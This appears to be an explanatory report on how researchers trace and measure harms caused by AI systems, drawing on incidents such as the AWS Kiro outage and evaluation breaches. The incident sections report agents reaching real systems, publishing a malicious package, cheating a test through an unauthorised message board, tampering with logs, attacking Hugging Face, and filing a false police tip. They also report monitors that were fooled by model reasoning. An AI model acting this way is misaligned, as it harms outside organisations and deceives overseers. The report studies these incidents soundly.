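Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing services to other organisations, so one failure there can affect many of them. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an AWS outage the previous December, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, both small but "entirely foreseeable".

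Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denies that AI caused it. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, it had earlier told the Financial Times that a second incident did not involve a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

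These accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened in December. The agent's action and the engineer's permissions may both have been necessary for the outage. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and an engineer with the same permissions but no agent might have chosen a less drastic repair. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the company's argument that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". This is true, but a company deciding whether to use such agents needs to know how often the issue would occur with each. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To show that they are not more common, it would have to compare outages per change with and without AI, for similar work.

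If Amazon's account is right, the failure did not spread to any other service. But even when R is 0.9, four failures in ten stop at the first component, so one contained outage is weak evidence of how far the next would spread. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. This should prevent some failures, but it would not limit how far the others spread.

### Simulating a crash

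When researchers can't experiment on a real system, they can experiment on a model of it. An *agent-based model* of a market gives many simulated traders rules to follow and lets them interact. Researchers can run the same market with and without a large sale, observe both potential outcomes, and calculate the sale's exact effect in the simulation. The real market will respond in the same way only if real traders behave enough like the simulated ones, which researchers have to assume because the simulation doesn't show it.

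Researchers can check such a model by testing whether it reproduces a known event. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates a market at a quarter of the real scale, with one fund's sales set to match those of the distressed seller in the 2010 flash crash. Simulated prices crashed and recovered much as real prices had. The simulation did not reproduce the long period of volatility that followed the real crash, because its traders used simple rules that gave them no lasting response to volatility. The model may therefore be useful for studying the first few minutes of a crash, but not its aftermath.

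Other researchers check only whether a model reproduces general features of financial markets. *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, 2014) reports that a model of slow and fast traders passes this check. In the model, crashes become more frequent but shorter when fast traders cancel more of their orders. Passing the check is weak evidence for that effect, because models with different causes of crashes can reproduce the same features.

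The same difficulty arises when researchers fit a model to detailed data. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016) discusses earlier work in which different settings for traders' behaviour fitted the data about equally well. Crashes might begin when fast traders withdraw under one group of settings, and when slow traders panic under another. A limit on fast trading would prevent crashes in the first case but not in the second, and researchers could not tell from past prices which was right. A stronger test would be to use the model to predict the effect of a real rule change, such as the automatic trading pauses that US regulators introduced for individual shares after the crash.

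### Marketplaces populated by AI agents

Simulated traders are more realistic if the real market will also consist of AI agents, because researchers can use the same models in the simulation. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which some agents order meals for customers and others represent restaurants. A customer's gain from an order is

U = V × F − P,

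where V is the value of a suitable meal and P is the price. F is 1 if the order meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it does not.

When the agents received only the three best matches, some models came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With an ordinary search, giving them 100 results instead of three reduced that gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. In a real market, this would encourage restaurants to invest in faster replies instead of better meals.

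Bansal and colleagues compared these results with baselines calculated from the same invented customers and restaurants, such as always choosing the cheapest restaurant that serves the right dishes. The comparison shows how well the agents did in the simulated market, but not how a real market would perform. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may choose less hastily.

*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates what happens when some participants in a market switch to a different model. In its main setup, 100 agents using one model trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copy the entire market, switch 20 agents to another model and let trading continue for a week. Each copy starts with the same goods and history, so if two copies differ only in the model the 20 agents switch to, their results should diverge only because of that model or chance. The other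 80 agents keep their original model, so any effect of the switch on their results is a spillover.

The goods in *BazaarBench* come from a public sample of 20,367 eBay items, so the stock is realistic. But the users the agents represent are invented, and real users might give their agents different goals or take over when a deal goes wrong.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) is a more demanding check because it compares AI agents with people in similar experiments. In its market, sellers know better than customers what the customers need, as a mechanic does with a car. Sellers can profit by recommending the wrong repair or by charging for work they have not done. In theory, letting customers verify which repair they received should raise the market's total income from 12 to 24 points per round. In repeated rounds with GPT-5.1 agents, it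 brought no improvement.

Customers took part more often in the AI markets than in the human ones, prices were lower, and business was concentrated among fewer sellers. The benefits of market rules were also less stable than among people and often reversed. A regulator who used AI agents to forecast how people would respond to a rule could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Results from human experiments could be just as misleading about a market in which AI agents buy and sell.

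### Maps of dependent services

Cloud applications often consist of many small programs called *microservices*, such as one for logins and another for payments. A *service-dependency graph* shows which services rely on which others, so engineers can use it as a causal diagram for failures. If payments rely on logins, for example, a login failure should also stop payments. But *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) explains that an accurate graph is difficult to draw because the dependencies change while the application runs.

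Engineers can test methods that use such graphs by breaking one service on purpose and seeing whether the method identifies it. *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?* (Buljić, 2026) used 375 such faults in three test applications. Each method was scored out of 1, with higher scores for ranking the broken service nearer the top of its list of suspects. A model that used the graph scored 0.867, and the same model without information from neighbouring services scored 0.862, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

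Buljić also found that a high score could reflect knowledge of the benchmark. Its creators had broken only five services in each application. A program given the list of those five, but no measurements of the fault, ranked the broken service in its top five in 99.7% of cases. The model with the graph scored only 0.613 on an application excluded from its training. A simple rule that picks the service with the most unusual measurements scored 0.797 on both familiar and unfamiliar applications. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only three applications. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), which evaluates 21 methods for finding the source of a failure, similarly warns that results on synthetic data may not carry over to real systems.

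These tests measure how well a method finds the source of a failure, not how well it forecasts the spread. But an operator could also use deliberate faults to test an AI agent before deployment. Engineers would cause each fault in a copy of the application, several times with the agent allowed to intervene and several times without it, and count the services that failed. This would estimate the agent's effect on R without relying on a correct graph. The estimate would be too low if the copy left out customers who keep resending failed requests, or other companies' systems that the agent could overload.

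## How is a single incident traced back to an AI system's action?

To find the actual cause of a particular outage or breach, investigators usually begin with the *but-for test*, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. If Y is 1 when the harm occurs and 0 when it does not, the test requires Y(1) = 1 with the action and Y(0) = 0 without it, in this one case.

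Several causes can pass the test at once. In Amazon's December outage, for example, both the AI agent's action and the engineer's broad permissions may have passed. The test can also miss causes.

### When two causes would each suffice

Suppose a bank freezes an account whenever a fraud-detection service reports it. Two AI agents, run by different companies, report the same innocent customer at the same moment, and the bank freezes the account. If either report had been missing, the other would still have led to the freeze, so neither report caused it under the but-for test.

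Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), repair the test by letting investigators change other facts before they apply it. They describe a case with equations. Here A and B are 1 if the first and second agents report the customer, and F is 1 if the bank freezes the account:

F = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, and otherwise F = 0.

If B is set to 0, the account is frozen when A is 1 and open when A is 0, so the first report is an actual cause. The same test shows that the second report is one too.

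If investigators could change any fact, almost anything would count as a cause. Suppose instead that the first report arrives at 9:00 and the bank acts on it, then discards the second report at 9:05 because the account is already frozen. Only the first report caused this freeze. The equations now need another variable for whether the bank acted on the second report. If investigators hold that variable at its actual value, "no", the account would have stayed open without the first report, so the first report passes the test. The second report passes only if investigators imagine the bank acting on it, which never happened. Halpern and Pearl rule this out by requiring that a cause still produce the outcome when the steps between the two are set back to their actual values.

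The verdict depends on the equations, so an investigator who left out the extra variable would wrongly count both reports as causes. The verdict also does not show how much each cause contributed. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) proposes a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the action makes a difference. For the two simultaneous reports, k is 1, so each has a degree of 1/2.

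### From a risk ratio to one case

Often nobody knows the steps well enough to write such equations, and the only evidence is an average. Suppose that in one year 30 of every 1,000 firms using an AI coding tool have a serious outage, compared with 20 of every 1,000 similar firms without it. The *risk ratio*, RR, is 30/20 = 1.5. If 20 of the 30 outages would have happened anyway, the tool caused the other 10. The chance that it caused any given one, called the *probability of causation*, is

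10/30 = 1 − 1/RR = 1/3.

This calculation assumes no confounding and *monotonicity*, which here means that the tool never prevents an outage. Suppose the tool prevented all 20 outages that its users would otherwise have had, and caused 30 new ones among other users. The rates would still be 30 and 20, but the tool would have caused every outage among its users. Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) shows that without monotonicity, 1 − 1/RR is only a lower limit.

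Interference can also make the figure too low. If 5 of the 20 outages at firms without the tool came from faulty AI-written updates from suppliers, the rate in a world without the tool would be 15. The risk ratio would then be 2 and the probability one half.

Courts have used this reasoning. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. They had to show that the drug was more likely than not the cause, so the US appeals court looked for evidence that it more than doubled the risk.

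One third is also an average over all 30 outages. If a firm's logs show that the tool deleted a database a minute before the firm's outage, the probability that the tool caused that outage is far higher. AI agents often leave unusually detailed logs, which record their reasoning as well as their actions.

### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through the records of 141,006 runs of the company's own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic began the search after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test. In Anthropic's evaluations, a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them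 access. In six runs, models reached real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

The search missed a batch of transcripts. According to a later Anthropic assessment, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in the batch when they came across it in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

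Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the second search was thorough. A search that detects half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. An AI reviewer may also accept another model's mistaken reasoning. When Anthropic tested a set of monitors that read models' reasoning, the monitors missed the most worrying of the incidents because the model's reasoning convinced them that nothing in the incident was real.

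In that incident Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The registry removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. This part of the chain is easy to trace, because nobody could have installed the package if the model had not published it. Many more systems might have installed it if the registry had removed it more slowly, so the number of installations depended on the registry's defences as well as the model's action. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The model went on to reach one company's live database.

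### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had mostly described the real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning, and Anthropic took this to be what the models believed. In a later assessment, Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour, citing *biased reasoning*, in which a model dismissed evidence that the systems were real, and *recklessness*, in which a model pursued its task despite possible harm.

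The operational error remains a but-for cause, since Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all the incidents. But Anthropic has changed its view of the models' mistaken belief. If that belief explained the harmful actions, a model that recognised the systems as real should have stopped.

Anthropic tested this with *resampling experiments*, which change the evidence a model sees in a recorded transcript, then re-run the model from that point to see whether its action changes. The table gives the main results for Mythos 5 and for an unreleased research model involved in another incident.

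| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the systems are real | Says they may be real in 88% of re-runs, up from 11%, but acts outside the exercise in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system is real | Never continues by the original route, but looks for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems are in scope | Stops in 90% if the reminder comes last, and in 40% if it comes three turns earlier |
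| Research model | None | Stops within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced by a fictitious one | Never stops within ten actions |
| Research model | A statement that the company is real, inserted into the model's reasoning | Always stops |

The first result counts against the July account, because stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation but had no clear effect on what it did. However, the model may have written that a system could be real without concluding that it was. It did abandon its original route when told plainly that the system was real, so near-certainty may have mattered where doubt did not. Anthropic calls continuing despite such doubt recklessness.

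The reminders suggest that the model's own earlier activity is another cause. Three more turns of work reduced the share of re-runs that stopped from 90% to 40%. An early action that does no damage itself can therefore contribute to a harmful one much later in the run.

In the original run, the research model recognised a real company and stopped its attack, which Anthropic cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism. But the model stopped in only 5.5% of the runs resampled from that point. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time, and within 400 actions about 90% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

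That model's original target had shut down partway through the run. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model stopped in every re-run within four turns of finding the target gone. The lack of a permitted way to stop was therefore probably a cause too, and the exercise's designers were responsible for that omission.

A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. A correction that works for one model may therefore do little for another, even in similar exercises.

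### Limits of resampling

These experiments can't recreate the original events exactly. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model simulated the outside systems, and its responses may have differed from theirs. Each re-run also began partway through, with the model's earlier misbehaviour still in the transcript. The results therefore show the effect of changing the evidence at that point, not what would have happened if the evidence had been clear from the start. Other AI models graded the outcomes, and Anthropic puts more trust in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

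Even a perfect re-run would give only a probability, because a model may act differently each time it runs from the same starting point. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The formula for the probability of causation implies that a newer model would have avoided such an action in at least 1 − 30/80, or about 60%, of the runs in which Mythos 5 took one. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figure may not apply to real systems.

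Anthropic revised its account based on other evidence as well as resampling. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model's answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent, and tools for reading its internal activity gave weak evidence of doubts that it had not written down. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers more than the resampling, because researchers have more experience with them.

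The company was also investigating its own products. It has since given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to conduct or at least review such investigations, and to ask how training and deployment conditions led to the behaviour.

### Tracing from the receiving end

Hugging Face had to work backwards from the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of the company's systems. Hugging Face had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events, using AI for much of the work, but did not know which model had produced them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which it recovered from logs that the agent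 had left on an outside computing service. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, so the total is a poor guide to how many contributed to the breach.

OpenAI had the opposite problem. It had records of the agents' actions but did not know what they had led to. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk by OpenAI to describe how the incidents were linked. After the disclosure of 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI might also be a victim of the same attacker. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the breach, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

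Finding the company responsible did not show which agents' actions mattered. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. With so many agents involved, each may fail the but-for test. If any agent could have done the work of any other, each one's degree of responsibility would be 1/700, although together they plainly caused the breach. It would be more useful to ask whether the attack would have happened without the message board.

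The records were not entirely reliable either. According to Greenblatt, some agents tried to tamper with logs to hide their cheating from the test's scoring system. METR (2026) also notes that OpenAI first supplied incomplete transcripts, then provided a fuller set in mid-August.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

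Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The risk ratio per run is therefore about 7, and the formula would give a probability of at least 86% that choosing Mythos 5 over GPT-5.6 Sol caused the actions in any one of the nine runs. But the formula assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. A single run may therefore have led to several others. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

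AISI also found a mistake in its instructions that, in some runs, led the agent to conclude wrongly that the exercise had no permitted solution. The mistake may have been a but-for cause in those runs, but it can't explain all ten, because agents also behaved this way with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### A false tip and twenty visa forms

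Anthropic then searched its transcripts for less serious incidents and published the results on 9 October 2026. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the invented claim: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

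The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Officials have not explained why, which makes it hard to judge whether a slightly different tip would have got through. The model had left the name and contact fields blank, and the police learned where the tip came from only because Anthropic told them. If detectives had received the tip, they might have spent 81 days looking for a person nobody had seen.

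The model's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms. A ban on submitting forms might have made the false tip less likely without ruling it out. Search Engine Journal describes another test in which the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times anyway, because it expected another confirmation page.

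The US State Department disclosed that Anthropic's models had submitted 20 visa applications through its website. The department did not process them because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic's own report describes a model that submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that the report does not name the agency that received the form. An outsider therefore can't tell whether that mistake explains any of the 20 applications.

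### The strike on a school in Minab

In all these incidents, someone eventually published a record of what the AI system did. No such record is public for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the US-Israeli war that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

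US officials cited in press reports blame the strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

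These statements could all be true together. Software can work as designed and still be a cause of what follows. A human decision doesn't rule out an AI system's influence either, since the decision may mediate that influence.

Whether AI was a but-for cause depends on what planners would have done without it. Suppose an old database wrongly listed the school as a military building. If analysts working by hand would have relied on the same entry, they might have chosen the same target, and the AI system would have made no difference. But if working more slowly would have given them time to check a recent image, the system could have been a cause by speeding up the work, even if it reproduced the database perfectly. In either case, a warning that someone acted on might have prevented the strike.

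To decide between these possibilities, investigators would need to know when the school became a target, what the system displayed, who reviewed it and how long they had. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

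## What makes downstream effects so hard to measure?

Missing records, like those of the Minab strike, are one obstacle to measuring downstream effects, but others remain even when the records are complete. Collecting more data overcomes some of these, but others cause an error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so more data only makes a wrong answer look more certain.

### When is an outcome final?

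Evaluators usually score an AI agent's work as soon as the agent stops. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, identify two conditions that such a score needs. Under *outcome finality*, no later event can change the scored result. Under *cross-unit separation*, one run cannot change another run's starting conditions or result.

Suppose an agent instructs a bank's software to make a payment, and the software accepts the instruction but doesn't make the payment until overnight. An evaluator who checks immediately will record a failure, even though the payment will have gone through by morning. If the next run uses the same account, it may also start with the wrong balance. The evaluator would have to wait until morning to get the first result right, and also give each run its own account to keep the delayed payment from affecting the next run.

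Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated both problems by replaying fixed sequences of tool calls, so that no model's behaviour could vary. Each run asked a local service to store a value, and the service did so immediately or after 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, with 50 trials at each setting. All 150 delayed trials were scored as failures at the end of the run but eventually succeeded. The researchers therefore counted 50 successes out of 200 when they scored the same actions immediately, and 200 when they waited.

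In a second test, the researchers followed each run with a second run, which stored its own value and succeeded if that value was still there at scoring. When the two runs shared storage, the first run's late write replaced the second run's value in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened in 200 pairs with separate storage, or in another 200 pairs in which they waited for the first write to finish and then restored the service.

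These counts do not measure how often either problem occurs in real evaluations. The researchers built the delays and the shared storage into the experiment, and both figures are 150 out of 200 because three of the four settings included a delay. In 600 control trials with a service that finished each write before replying, early and final scores always agreed. Carry-over does happen in practice. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, for example, agents used instructions that an earlier agent had left.

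Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documents of ten agent evaluation protocols, including SWE-bench and τ-bench, to see whether a reader could check the two conditions.

| What the documents explain | Fully | Partly | Not at all | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How evaluators reset the environment or deliberately keep its state | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens to unfinished operations before scoring | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
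| Why each run counts as a separate observation | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The ten protocols are not a representative sample, and only one reviewer classified the documents. Evaluators may also have safeguards they do not describe in public.

Running more trials would not correct a score measured too early to capture downstream effects. If runs affect each other, more trials can also make the score look more precise than it is. For example, τ-bench reports the probability that an agent succeeds in all of several independent attempts. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts is 41% (0.8⁴) when the attempts are independent, but 80% when they always succeed or fail together.

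The remedy is to define the outcome and its deadline in advance, such as "payment made within 24 hours", and to report any result still open at the deadline as unresolved. Casheekar and Tangirala propose keeping an *open-effects record*, which lists the operations and resources that could still change the result or affect another run, along with the current status of each and the evidence for that status. If runs remain connected, the evaluator can count each connected group as one observation. These steps don't make a test safe, because waiting to see how a harmful operation ends allows the harm to happen.

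### Outcomes that arrive late

An evaluator can observe some outcomes, such as a payment, within a day, but others take years, and a company deciding whether to keep an AI tool can seldom wait that long. Researchers therefore often use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Companies commonly combine several early measurements into a *surrogate index*, which uses past data to predict the later outcome.

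Suppose an online shop tests an AI agent that handles customers' problems. The shop wants to know how many customers will leave within a year, but after a month it has data only on complaints. In the past, 30% of customers who complained left within a year, compared with 10% of the others. The AI agent reduces the share of customers who complain from 20% to 10%, so the predicted share who leave is

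0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14% without AI,  0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12% with AI.

The prediction relies on *surrogacy*, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) traces to Prentice's 1989 work. In this example, surrogacy means that customers with the same complaint record are equally likely to leave whether or not they dealt with the AI agent. The prediction also requires *comparability*, meaning that complaints predict departures as well now as they did in the past.

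Surrogacy fails if the AI agent affects departures in a way that the early measurement misses. Complaints may have fallen partly because the agent made it harder to complain, and some frustrated customers may leave without complaining. If the share of non-complainers who leave rises from 10% to 15%, then 16.5% of all customers leave with the agent in use. The agent would then increase departures by 2.5 percentage points, although the shop predicted a reduction of 2 points. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*.

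A hidden common cause can also mislead the shop, even if the agent affects departures only through complaints. Loyal customers may complain less and stay longer, in which case the past 20-point gap in departures between customers who complained and those who didn't partly reflects loyalty. If preventing a complaint lowers a customer's chance of leaving by only 5 points, the agent reduces departures by 0.5 points instead of the estimated 2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that estimates based on surrogates can exaggerate long-term effects in this way.

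Testing the agent on more customers for the same month would solve neither problem. Measuring more about each customer, such as how often they return to the site, makes it more likely that the early data capture everything the agent does. But many AI tools stay in use and continue to affect people after the early measurements end. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against both surrogacy and comparability in data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash.

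To avoid the surrogacy assumption, they find past experiments whose effects over the first 20 days resembled those of the new one, and use them to predict its effect on day 55. This requires many long experiments, including some that resemble the new one, and a company introducing its first AI agent may have none. Fifty-five days is also short compared with the years it might take to see whether newcomers can still start a career in a market where cover letters have lost their value.

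### Harms too rare to appear in tests

More data does help with rare harms, but the amount needed can be impractical. If each trial independently causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

When a test finds no harm, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials. *Missing data as data* attributes the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 trials without harm, the bound is about 1 in 1,000, so a system that takes 10 million actions a day could cause 10,000 harms a day and still be consistent with the test. The true number may be zero, but lowering the bound to one harm a day would take 30 million trials without harm.

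The rule assumes that evaluators notice every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients. If evaluators detect only half of all harms, the bound doubles to 1 in 500, or 20,000 harms a day.

Risk is also harder to estimate when an agent can retry after failing. Evaluators sometimes divide a dangerous task into milestones and test the agent on each separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They calculate, with 97.5% confidence, how many attempts it could make in actual use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent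 keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in actual use than in the test, which the test cannot establish.

Evaluators can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on the situations where failures are most likely, then weighting the results to match ordinary use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this method, called *importance sampling*, to language models. For example, suppose that 1% of requests involve deleting files and that no other request can cause the harm. If 3,000 trials of these requests cause no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 for these requests and 1 in 100,000 for all requests. The upper bound on daily harms is then 100 instead of 10,000. This bound would be wrong if other requests could also cause the harm, so it is sensible to keep some ordinary requests in the test.

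Because a model may give different answers to the same request, evaluators can also estimate the probability that a request produces a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer has appeared yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for each test request in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 100,000 requests will produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

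Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones, and it relies on only the ten riskiest test requests. It forecasts harmful answers, so predicting harm would also require knowing how often people act on them.

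### Not knowing who used AI

Researchers who study past records often have to guess who used AI. Suppose that 80% of the developers they label as AI users really use it, and 70% of those they label as non-users really do not. If AI users complete 20 tasks a week and non-users complete 10, the averages for the labelled groups are

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13.

The observed difference is 5 tasks, half the true difference of 10. In general, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by the sum of the two accuracy rates minus 1, which here is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A researcher who knows both rates can correct the estimate by dividing it by 0.5, if the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome.

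A model's labelling errors are often related to the outcome being studied. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work, then compared the pay of remote and other jobs. The model rarely labelled an office job as remote, so checking only the jobs it labelled as remote would have made the labels look accurate. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs that it found. It tended to miss brief mentions of remote work in long postings, which were often for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. A larger sample would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting this bias.

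In the German petrol study, a station that bought the software but hardly changed its pricing would have counted as a non-adopter, so the study may overstate the effect on a typical adopter. Similar errors could affect studies of AI use, since developers who carefully rewrite their AI tools' output may be both more productive and harder to identify as AI users.

*Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) shows that mislabelling who received a treatment can reverse the apparent direction of its effect. Suppose 80% of the people labelled as AI users really use it, and it helps them complete 5 more tasks a week. Suppose 30% of the people labelled as non-users also use it, and it helps them complete 20 more. Average output then rises by 4 tasks in the first group and 6 in the second, so AI appears to reduce output by 2 tasks. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified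 Treatment* (2022) adds that the labelled groups may not follow parallel trends without the treatment, even if the real users and non-users would.

Farahat's remedy is to check a sample from both labelled groups by hand and use the errors to correct the estimate. The checkers should not see the outcome, because it could influence their judgement. They also have to read many records from the group labelled untreated, because it is large and few of its records are missed cases. Checking by hand works for remote jobs because the posting usually shows whether the job is remote. Finished code may not show whether its author used AI, so researchers may need surveys or usage logs, and the logs are often split between several companies.

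### Models that change during a study

A drug stays the same throughout a medical trial, but a company can update an AI model at any time without telling researchers. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance. One of them was planning a cybersecurity experiment and noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Over a three-month study, such a change could leave participants in effect using different tools.

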